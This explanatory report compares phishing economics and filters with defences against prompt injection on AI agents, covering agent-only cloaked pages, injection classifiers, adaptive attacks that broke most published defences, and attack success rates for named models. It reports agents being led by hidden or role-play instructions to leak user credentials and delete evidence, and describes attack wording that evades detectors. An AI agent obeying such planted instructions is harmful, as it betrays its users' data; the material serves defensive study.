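Giving the filter the agent's copy of the page solves only the problem of cloaking. An attacker can still pad the page with harmless words or write text that misleads the filter's own model. Sharing the copy also doesn't help blocklists, whose operators would have even more trouble with these pages than with ordinary phishing. People who fall for a cloaked phishing page can report it afterwards, but Chen and colleagues point out that when only the agent reads the page, the user has no way to notice the difference.

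The researchers recommend that an AI service also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. That would have caught the sponsored text on the news site. But pages also change between visits for innocent reasons, such as new headlines and rotating advertisements, and a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites. At that rate, an agent that visits ten unrelated sites has a 53% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers' own method first measures how much a page changes between ordinary visits. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of sites, which lowers the chance over ten sites to about 9%, but it needs several extra copies of every page.

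Comparing copies also misses anything the site shows to everyone. The researchers searched the agents' copies for typical phrases addressed to AI systems and found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to ordinary browsers. Comparison therefore works better as an addition to inspecting the agent's copy than as a replacement for it.

Developers could make this kind of cloaking harder by having their agents look like ordinary browsers. This could also help agents avoid being blocked. When the researchers' software used AI names on a campus network, some sites refused it, but 61% of those refusals disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. Chen and colleagues argue instead for signed requests that prove which agent is visiting, so that honest agents can get in without disguising themselves. But a signature that lets a news site recognize and admit an agent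 would also let a malicious site recognize the agent and show it a different page.

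## What decides the contest between attackers and detectors over time?

Phishers give something up with every trick they use against a filter. A new domain costs money, and padding a page with harmless words takes time and may put off some victims. When the filter's operator responds, the phisher must decide whether another trick is worth it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer.

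### The game

The defender first picks a classifier. The attacker then finds the changes that would get a spam message through with the least loss to the attacker, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the value of a delivered message. The loss can be something other than money, such as when a spammer swaps so many words that the email no longer sells the product. The defender loses when the filter makes mistakes, and blocking a legitimate email usually does far more harm than letting spam through.

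A defender who expects this behaviour can pick a better classifier. Let *A*(*x*) be the disguised version of a spam message *x*. When a message *x*′ arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the originals that the attacker would have turned into it:

P(*x*′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′

If a lot of common spam could cheaply become this message, the message is suspicious even though its words look harmless.

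Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each change made to it, so the attacker could make up to 20 changes without a net loss. Blocking a legitimate email counted ten times as much as missing spam.

| Attack | Spam missed by an ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the attack |
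|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The filter that expected added words also blocked no legitimate emails, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Spammers who disguise every message rarely send one that looks like undisguised spam, so a message that does is more likely to be legitimate.

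This was close to the best case for the defender, who knew the attacker's costs and method while the attacker didn't expect a response. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, with the attacker adding harmless words to spam, the contest never settled. The words appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as suspicious. The attacker dropped them until they looked harmless again, then went back to them, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. Retraining for ordinary drift doesn't account for this cycle, because the attacker's changes depend on the filter.

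### Two rounds with numbers

In this invented example, a mail service receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them phishing. Its filter flags any message with a total *z* above zero. It catches 90 of the phishing messages, each with a total of +3.2, and blocks one legitimate message. A delivered phishing message earns the attacker 5 cents on average. Each harmless word the attacker adds lowers the total by 1 and costs the attacker 1 cent, because padding makes the message less convincing. The defender gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for each missed phishing message, and loses ten for each blocked legitimate message.

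| | Phishing delivered | Legitimate emails blocked | Defender's points | Attacker's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attacker adapts | 10 | 1 | 969 | $0.50 |
| Round 1: attacker adds four words to each caught message | 100 | 1 | 789 | $1.40 |
| Round 2: defender halves the weight of harmless words | 10 | 5 | 925 | $0.50 |

In round 2 the attacker could still get past the filter with seven words per message. But seven words cost 7 cents and a delivered message earns only 5, so the attacker doesn't try. The drawback for the defender is that four more emails are blocked.

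If a language model can write the extra words so naturally that each one costs only half a cent in lost victims, seven words cost 3.5 cents and all 90 messages get through again. The defender could halve the weights once more, which would force the attacker to add 13 words at a cost of 6.5 cents, but this would also block more legitimate emails.

### When an attack stops paying

The same reasoning applies to a whole campaign. A phisher who is in it for the money carries on as long as

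*N* × *s* × *v* > *C*

where *N* is the number of people the attack reaches, *s* the share of them who fall for it, *v* the average amount the phisher gets from each victim and *C* the cost of the campaign, including the phisher's time.

Suppose a phishing page would get 200 visitors, 2% of them would lose money, and the average loss would be $200. The phisher would collect $800, for a profit of $300 if the campaign costs $500. In the rough model of a 21-hour attack, browser warnings left the phisher with about 57% of the victims. That would reduce the $800 to $456, and the campaign would lose $44. The warnings come too late for more than half of the victims, but a phisher who expects them has no reason to start the campaign.

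Raising the cost by more than $300 would have the same effect without blocking any visits. Google likewise intends the defences for Chrome's agent to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm.

But cheap attacks require much better filters. If the campaign costs only $50, the filter has to protect about 94% of the would-be victims before the phisher loses money.

Phishing kits are one reason attacks are cheap. A 2006 newspaper story described a phisher who had bought the necessary software for $60. According to Oest and colleagues, newer kits can include cloaking, prompt victims for detailed financial information, and intercept two-factor login codes as victims type them. Other sellers offer services that run much of the attack for the buyer. If a developer spends $10,000 on a new way past a filter and sells it to 1,000 phishers, each pays only $10. Shared kits also help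 defenders, because a filter that learns to recognise the kit affects all 1,000 phishers until the developer updates the kit.

### What phishers earn

Phishing can be widespread without paying well. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishers to fishermen who share a fishing ground. Anyone can join, and every theft leaves less for the rest, partly because victims become more careful. More people take up phishing until the average return per hour falls to what an hour costs them, including the wages they give up. At that point, phishers as a group steal only as much as their effort costs.

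The model has a surprising consequence. Suppose that *E* hours of phishing bring in *E* × (100 − *E*) dollars in total, so the average return is 100 − *E* dollars an hour:

| Cost of an hour's phishing | Hours of phishing | Total stolen |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| $20 | 80 | $1,600 |

When the cost falls from $50 to $20, phishers work more and steal less in total. Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing was already overcrowded in this way, since one survey estimated that 66% of people had received phishing emails.

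They also estimated total losses at $61 million a year, a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. They took 0.37% of 165 million American web users as giving a password to a phishing site each year, assumed that half of those lost money, and used a median loss of $200. Divided equally among the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in one underground market, the total would be about $540 each.

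The estimate is probably too low, because a total depends on the mean loss, not the median. The survey's mean was $886, which would give about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because a few people who exaggerate can inflate it, but some large losses may be real. Average income can also mislead. A small number of campaigns account for most victims, so a few phishers may do well while most earn very little. Herley and Florêncio suggest that some experienced phishers make money by selling services to beginners who believe stories of easy riches.

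### The price of attacking an agent

Attacks on agents look closer to the first row of that table, where there are few attackers and cheaper attacks lead to more theft. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for known injection phrases, had its Gemini model sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. Only a small number tried to steal data, and those were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search would miss less obvious wording.

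Google expects more and better attacks because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to automate their own work, but it gives no figures for how much this saves them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a trade in injection tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month (reported in Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. A single $200 theft would cover a month's subscription at that price. But Proofpoint doesn't know how reliably the tools work, and the sellers may be earning more from hopeful beginners than the beginners earn from victims, a pattern Herley and Florêncio described.

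The value of a victim also depends on what the agent can do. An AI that can only summarise pages is low-risk, according to a researcher at the security company Forcepoint cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. An agent that can make payments or send files gives the attacker a much larger *v*, so the same filter may be good enough for the summariser but too weak for the agent.

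### Nine months of testing blocklists

A defender can only respond to failures it knows about. For *PhishTime*, Oest and colleagues looked at 4,393 real phishing addresses aimed at PayPal customers and found 183 that the blocklists failed to block promptly. They copied the tricks on those pages into 2,862 harmless test sites and launched them in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. They reported the sites to the anti-phishing bodies and checked at least every ten minutes for a week whether browsers were blocking them.

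| Weakness | Evidence | After the researchers reported it |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal's crawler stopped visiting most reported sites | Google's list caught 65% of plain phishing sites in September, and at least 98% in every other round | PayPal fixed the problem |
| Crawlers couldn't complete simple tasks | Google's list caught none of 324 sites that required a click, a CAPTCHA or a mouse movement | Google asked for details |
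| Phone browsers lagged behind | Chrome blocked all the phone-only sites on computers and none on phones | Google said it was working on the gap |
| Opera had too few sources | Opera blocked 60.5% of plain sites on computers and 3.7% on phones | Opera added sources, which also closed its phone gap |
| Bit.ly left malicious short links working | It disabled 98% of one set of links in the first round, but only one link after the researchers changed their account key | Bit.ly didn't reply |

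A single test in May or July would have shown Google's list catching every plain phishing site. The researchers found the September failure only because they kept repeating the same test. Among sites they had reported only to PayPal, Google's list caught 44% in May but 9% in September, and PayPal's crawler hadn't visited most of them. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, but this suggested that a fault in one company's system had weakened protection in several browsers.

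Two of the researchers worked at PayPal, so the study was more independent of the browser makers than of PayPal. The study's phishing sites all imitated one brand and looked the same in every round, which may have made later ones easier to recognise. Even so, PayPal and Opera, two of the four organisations in the table, improved their protection because of the findings.

The study also tested a new Chrome extension for reporting phishing. The usual report contained only an address, and the extension added a screenshot, the page's code, the chain of redirects and details of the visitor's connection. The researchers reported 54 cloaked sites each way. Google's list caught 11 of the sites reported by address alone and 49 of those reported with evidence. The reports with evidence took longer to work, with a median of about ten hours, but by the fifth hour they had matched the coverage of the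 others. The researchers ran this comparison only once, though the difference is too large to be chance.

### Moving last, rehearsing and updating

Dalvi and colleagues got their best results when the defender moved last. In practice, the attacker usually moves last, because a filter has to be in use before it can stop anything. The title of a 2025 paper on injection defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to this order. A phishing page needs hours to collect its victims, so the defender can still respond during the attack. An injection in an email may succeed the first time an agent reads it, and in that case a response can protect only the next target.

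Attackers also do better if they can practise. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic, but gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier, such as Chrome's old weighted sum, to evade it. Attackers targeting agents can practise against more than the filter, because anyone can open an account with a commercial agent, point it at their own page and see whether the injection works with every defence switched on.

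Each attempt to get past the filters on a company's servers leaves a record, so the company can look for accounts that keep triggering them. A phisher who tests a page in Chrome takes a similar risk, because the browser may send the page's address to Google. But an attacker who downloads a free injection detector can test attacks against it as often as they like without anyone noticing.

How quickly the defender can respond depends on which defence needs to change. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google's quickest response is to change a setting, for example to block text that matches a pattern or to require the user's confirmation. Improving a classifier takes longer. Google generates variations on the new attack, retrains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest, then runs simulated attacks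 with and without the improvement. Gavish doesn't say how long either response takes.

An attacker gets around a pattern rule by rewording the injection, much as a phisher gets around a blocklist entry by moving to a new address, but rewording is faster and free. A rule that requires confirmation before every payment is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on the wording.

Collecting more attacks for training doesn't necessarily help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Google's phishing engineers faced a similar problem and limited how many addresses each domain could contribute.

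### Who reports attacks on agents?

Anti-phishing works as well as it does partly because victims complain, banks notice fraudulent payments, and bodies such as the APWG pass reports to everyone who runs a filter. The vast majority of published reports of attacks on agents have so far come from researchers, according to a Proofpoint researcher quoted by Tarre.

One reason may be that attackers have mostly stuck to deceiving people, which still works. Another is that victims may never find out they were attacked. Proofpoint found one injection that instructed the agent to upload information and then delete evidence of the instruction.

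Several partial equivalents of the phishing reports existed in 2026:

- Google pays outside researchers who report injections. It adds their findings to an internal catalogue, along with attacks found by its own testers and attacks that others have published.
- Security companies publish injections they find on live sites. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes templates that recur across several domains, which suggests that the attackers share tools.
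- Chrome's agent still uses Safe Browsing, so it benefits from ordinary phishing reports when an attack comes from a known malicious site.

None of these seems to do for injections what the APWG does for phishing. A company that finds an attack can protect its own agent, but other companies may have to wait until someone publishes the attack.

A shared feed for injections would also need to contain more than web addresses. An address is little use if the injection is in a review on a real shop's site, or if the site shows it only to agents. Each report would have to include the exact text the agent received, what the agent did next and where it sent any data. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome's agent already keeps a work log, which could supply part of this. But the log of an agent that reads email may also contain the user's private messages, and someone would have to remove those before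 sharing it.

Anyone running such a feed would also have to deal with false reports. A dishonest shop could post an injection in a rival's reviews and then report the rival. Oest and colleagues argue that evidence makes false phishing reports easier to spot. For injections, evidence could also show which part of the page the text came from, so filters could ignore the review without blocking the shop.

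## How well do the filters placed in front of agents work?

The best filters for agents stop nearly all the attacks in fixed collections of known ones, but most published filters failed when researchers let the attacker adjust the attack to the filter.

### A small classifier over incoming text

The filter design that needs the least computing power is a small text model trained to recognise injections. Developers take a general-purpose model such as BERT and train it further on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all built this way. When the agent opens a page or calls a tool, the software around it first passes the returned text to the classifier. If the classifier flags the text, the software withholds it or stops the task.

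In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran Protect AI's classifier on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Liu also used. It missed 22% of the tool outputs that contained an injection and flagged 28% of the clean ones, close to the 30% that Liu measured. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants, fell from 54.5% to 18.9%. But under attack, the agent completed only 30% of its users' tasks, compared with 64% with no defence.

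Even so, classifiers are common in products. Chrome's agent has one, and Google sells a detector called Model Armor to other developers. Anthropic uses classifiers in its browser extension, and Microsoft offers a detection tool called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### A second model that removes the instructions

PromptArmor, the defence that Shi and colleagues proposed, uses an ordinary language model as the filter, with no extra training:

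1. The software sends each tool output to a guard model and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the guard model copies out the injected text.
3. The software finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.
4. The agent reads what is left and carries on with the user's task.

Because the agent can continue after the filter deletes suspicious text, the user doesn't lose the whole task when the filter detects an attack. A false alarm also does less damage than it would if the filter stopped the agent, although the user may have needed the deleted text.

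Shi and colleagues tested several defences on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An attacker's goal counted as achieved if any of four attacks succeeded:

| Defence | Clean outputs flagged | Injections missed | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
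| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

The agent ran on GPT-4.1 in every row. The same model carried out more than half of the attackers' goals as an agent, but it detected nearly every injection when it was used only to look for them. A guard model doesn't have to be harder to fool than the agent it protects, at least against these attacks.

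A language model used as a filter has to be fairly capable. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the injections until the researchers added a definition. The smallest model they tried, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, flagged 63% of the clean outputs. When they let it reason first, it missed 76% of the injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no mistakes of either kind.

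DataSentinel also uses a second model, which its developers deliberately made easy to hijack. The software asks this model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it, so the software flags the text. In the AgentDojo test, the model still repeated the word for about half of the injections, so DataSentinel missed them.

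All four attacks in the test used fixed wording, such as an order to ignore the previous instructions or a heading that announced an important message. A capable language model can recognise these easily. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested PromptArmor with a program that generated new attacks and refined the ones that worked best. The program's five best attacks succeeded only 0.34% of the time.

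That is a better test than the fixed attacks, but the program may not have been a strong attacker. Against an agent with no defence, the five attacks it found while PromptArmor was running succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for five it had found without PromptArmor. Either an attack has to become much weaker to get past the guard model, or the program wasn't good enough to find attacks that get past the guard model and still work well on the agent.

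### A check on the action

Chrome's critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal. MELON, a research defence, does this by running the agent twice. In the first run, the agent works on the user's request, and MELON records every tool call, such as sending an email or making a payment. In the second, MELON replaces the request with an instruction to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. If the agent tries to make the same payment again, the instruction to pay must have come from those outputs and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

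In tests by Shi and colleagues, MELON reduced the attack success rate to 3.2%, and the agent completed 59% of its tasks. MELON runs the agent a second time, which adds computation to every task, including the vast majority that nobody attacks.

OpenAI uses a narrower check in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covered the pages and bookmarks the agent opened in Atlas, and it covers searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode. It could therefore catch the fake restructuring email just by detecting that the agent was about to send an employee's name and address to a third party.

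Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an action check called Auto Mode. It replaces the permission prompts that users used to see before each command, and it has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, choosing the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each one. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero.

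Most of the new attacks came from automated searches, in which a program generated attacks, tested them on the defended system, and built on the versions that came closest to working. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They bypassed DataSentinel in every case. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did.

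Defences that aren't filters did no better. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses alongside other protections, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from trusted text. The attack success rate against it rose from about 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Many of the attacks that beat the classifiers read like routine office notes about company procedures. A classifier could catch them only with a threshold so low that it would also flag a lot of real office notes. The attacks still got through when the researchers combined several detectors.

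The automated attack on the classifiers could see the detector's confidence score after every attempt. A commercial service has no reason to reveal that score, so a real attacker may find this harder. But anyone who downloads a free detector can see its scores, and the people in the contest succeeded in every scenario with only limited feedback. In a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69% and the humans, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

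Nasr and colleagues also did not tightly limit computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. A filter that takes days of searching to break might still make a small theft unprofitable, unless many attackers share the cost.

PromptArmor wasn't one of the twelve, so its 0.34% still rests on its developers' own test. Most of the other developers had reported results just as good that didn't hold up, which is a reason not to rely on that number.

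### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, following the same formula as false alarms over many pages. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 87% within 200.

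Real attempts aren't independent, and published results for two of Anthropic's models show how much difference this makes. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
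|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

(The 63% in the second row matches the 1% example only by coincidence.)

The formula is close for 10 attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success for 100 or 200, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10 out of 100 situations and never in the other 90. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so if attempts were independent, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. But the attacker would succeed only in the 10 easy situations, however many times they tried.

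Even so, measured attack success rates rise a lot with repeated attempts. In coding, Opus 4.5 resisted 99.3% of single attacks but gave way in more than one in six cases when the attacker had 200 attempts.

The attacker's goal determines whether the success rate for one attempt or after many attempts matters more. Someone who puts an injection on a page that 10,000 agents read doesn't care which of them it hijacks. At 1% per agent, it will hijack 100 on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Someone who wants one executive's files can try different versions on their own account and send only the one that works. The executive's agent then faces only one attack, but the rate after many attempts is a better guide to the danger. That rate may overstate the danger somewhat, since a model can respond differently to the same text on another day.

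### Rates for current models

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.8 card gives separate results for each setting in which the model works, which other developers' cards don't do.

Anthropic also reports results with and without the safeguards it adds around the model. The first row below comes from Anthropic's page on the defences of its browser extension. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's figures.

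| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser | Individual attacks, with 100 attempts per test site | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Browser | Test sites where any attack worked | 0.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding | Single attempts | 7.0% | 2.1% |

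The rows count different things, so they don't form a trend. For example, the 1.4% is a share of individual attacks, and an attacker with 100 attempts at each site may have succeeded on a much larger share of the sites.

The setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, even over 200 attempts, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. Opus 4.8 let through about 31% of attacks in the browser without safeguards, compared with 7% in coding. OpenAI gives a single example for email, the fake restructuring message, which worked in 50% of its tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

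A newer model isn't always safer, either. In April, browser attacks on Mythos Preview worked on only one of 148 test sites, and Opus 4.8 did much worse a month later. Opus 4.8 also fell short of the perfect score Opus 4.6 had in coding. The attackers may have improved between tests, and the sites changed too, but a company that upgrades its agent can't assume the old results still apply.

Results since the summer are better. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). In July, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), which is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%,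 down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions, so the scores are not conclusive.

Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections in outside content. If each attempt has the remaining 2.87% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures don't show whose agent is safer.

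### When outsiders try something new

In June 2026, the security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser extensions, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's extension. It persuaded all six agents that they were playing a game in which the normal rules didn't apply, then got them to copy a user's login details (harmless test data) and send them to an attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of the agents objected. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's fix didn't work, and Perplexity closed the report without doing anything.

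Auto Mode also did well in testing before a targeted attack got past it. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the combination of Opus 5's training, injection probes and Auto Mode brought the attack success rate down to "~0". (Probes are usually small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text.) An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic also tested Auto Mode in 72 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. Heaton reports that a targeted attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The firm had run each scenario ten times, which makes the zero look more solid than it is, because repeating a scenario shows how consistently the agent resists that attack but reveals little about attacks left out of the test.

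The latest models can still fail new tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor (unconnected with the defence of the same name), uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has breached. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to publicise successful attacks, just as model developers have a reason to publicise attack success rates of zero.

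### Does a filter have to detect lies?

OpenAI argues that mature attacks usually get past input filters, or "AI firewalling", because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie.

To recognise the restructuring email as an attack, for example, a filter would need information on whether the colleague exists, whether the company uses that compliance system, and whether anyone authorised the assistant to send data there. A more capable guard model would lack this information too.

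PromptArmor points out that a guard model can compare incoming text with the user's request and flag a mismatch. This should work well when someone asks for a restaurant and a review contains instructions about bank transfers. It works less well for the restructuring email, because the user had asked about new employees and the email was about employee records.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of attacks these filters miss, and its argument applies mainly to carefully written ones. The attempts at theft Google found on the web were crude, and a filter can remove many like them without detecting lies. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, even though they broke every one they tried.

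In its browser tests, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. With Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards stopped about 83% of the attacks that would have beaten the model alone, and the figures for three other models were between 80% and 86%. The original safeguards stopped only 5% with Opus 4.5, presumably because they caught mostly attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. A filter's value as an extra layer depends on how many of the model's own failures it catches, so it is hard to judge from the filter's score alone.

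An injection that succeeds as often as the average attack in Anthropic's test would hijack about 800 of every 10,000 Opus 4.5 agents that read it without safeguards, and about 140 with the improved safeguards. An attacker who earns the same amount from each hijacked agent would lose about five-sixths of the income, which may be enough to make the attack unprofitable. An attacker targeting one particular person can keep rehearsing until something gets through, so the safeguards mostly add time and expense.

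## What changes when the agent is the one deceived?

A phishing page aimed at a person has to get past a filter and also fool the person. The filter scores the page's address, code and wording, while the person looks at the finished page and decides whether it seems to come from their bank. A change that helps with one can hurt with the other. For example, a phisher who removes the bank's logo to get past a logo detector also removes something that reassures the victim.

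When the target is an AI agent, both readers may be language models that read the same text. The case for worrying about this rests on three claims:

1. A filter and an agent built on similar models judge a page in similar ways.
2. The pages that the filter misses are therefore the ones most likely to fool the agent.
3. Many people use copies of the same agent, so an attack that fools one copy can fool them all.

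The similarity between the filter and the agent can also help the defender. If both read the same copy of a page, an attacker can't show one thing to the filter and another to the agent.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a filter misses 10% of scam pages, and an agent without a filter falls for 20% of all scam pages. If the two fail independently, 2% of scam pages get past the filter and fool the agent. But if the agent falls for 80% of the pages that the filter misses, 8% get through and fool it. The filter then prevents 60% of the agent's mistakes instead of 90%. Separate tests of the filter and the agent would give the same scores in both cases, so a developer has to test them together.

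Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula:

both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example the square root is 0.12, so a joint failure rate of 8% means a correlation of 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict with a probe of its internal signals. The errors had a correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. Yet mixing families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

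In the example, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 6.3% when the filter comes from the agent's own family. Switching to a filter from another family would lower the rate to 5.1%, while keeping the family and halving the filter's miss rate to 5% would lower it to 4.1%. A developer choosing a filter should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, so a more accurate filter can also share more of the agent's errors.

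### Rules and language models

One claim in that study was that 61 is larger than 72, and judging such a claim is very different from spotting a scam. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on actions that agents might take, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block. Four language models judged each action, and so did a set of 174 rules that searched its text for known patterns.

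Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have been missed by both, but 5.2% were. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the models, almost exactly what would be expected if the two failed independently.

The next table applies the correlations from both studies to the example of a filter that misses 10% and an agent that falls for 20%:

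| Pair tested | Correlation | Scam pages that would get past both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules and a language model (Yang) | 0.01 | 2.2% |
| Models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Models from the same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Two language models judging actions (Yang) | 0.43 | 7.2% |

The results for language models at least partly support the first two claims. Some of the correlation may come from cases that are hard for any reader, rather than from how the models read. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the correlation to difficulty, depending on the method, and couldn't show what caused the rest.

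A set of rules can be a useful second check even if it is less accurate than another model. Yang tried each combination of three language models and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed. Across the four combinations, the rules caught 86 of these misses, and a fourth language model caught 22. These figures treat sending an action to a person for review as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 against 21. But nobody was trying to evade the rules in this test. An attacker who knows them can word an action so that none applies. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% on a set of actions from unfamiliar areas.

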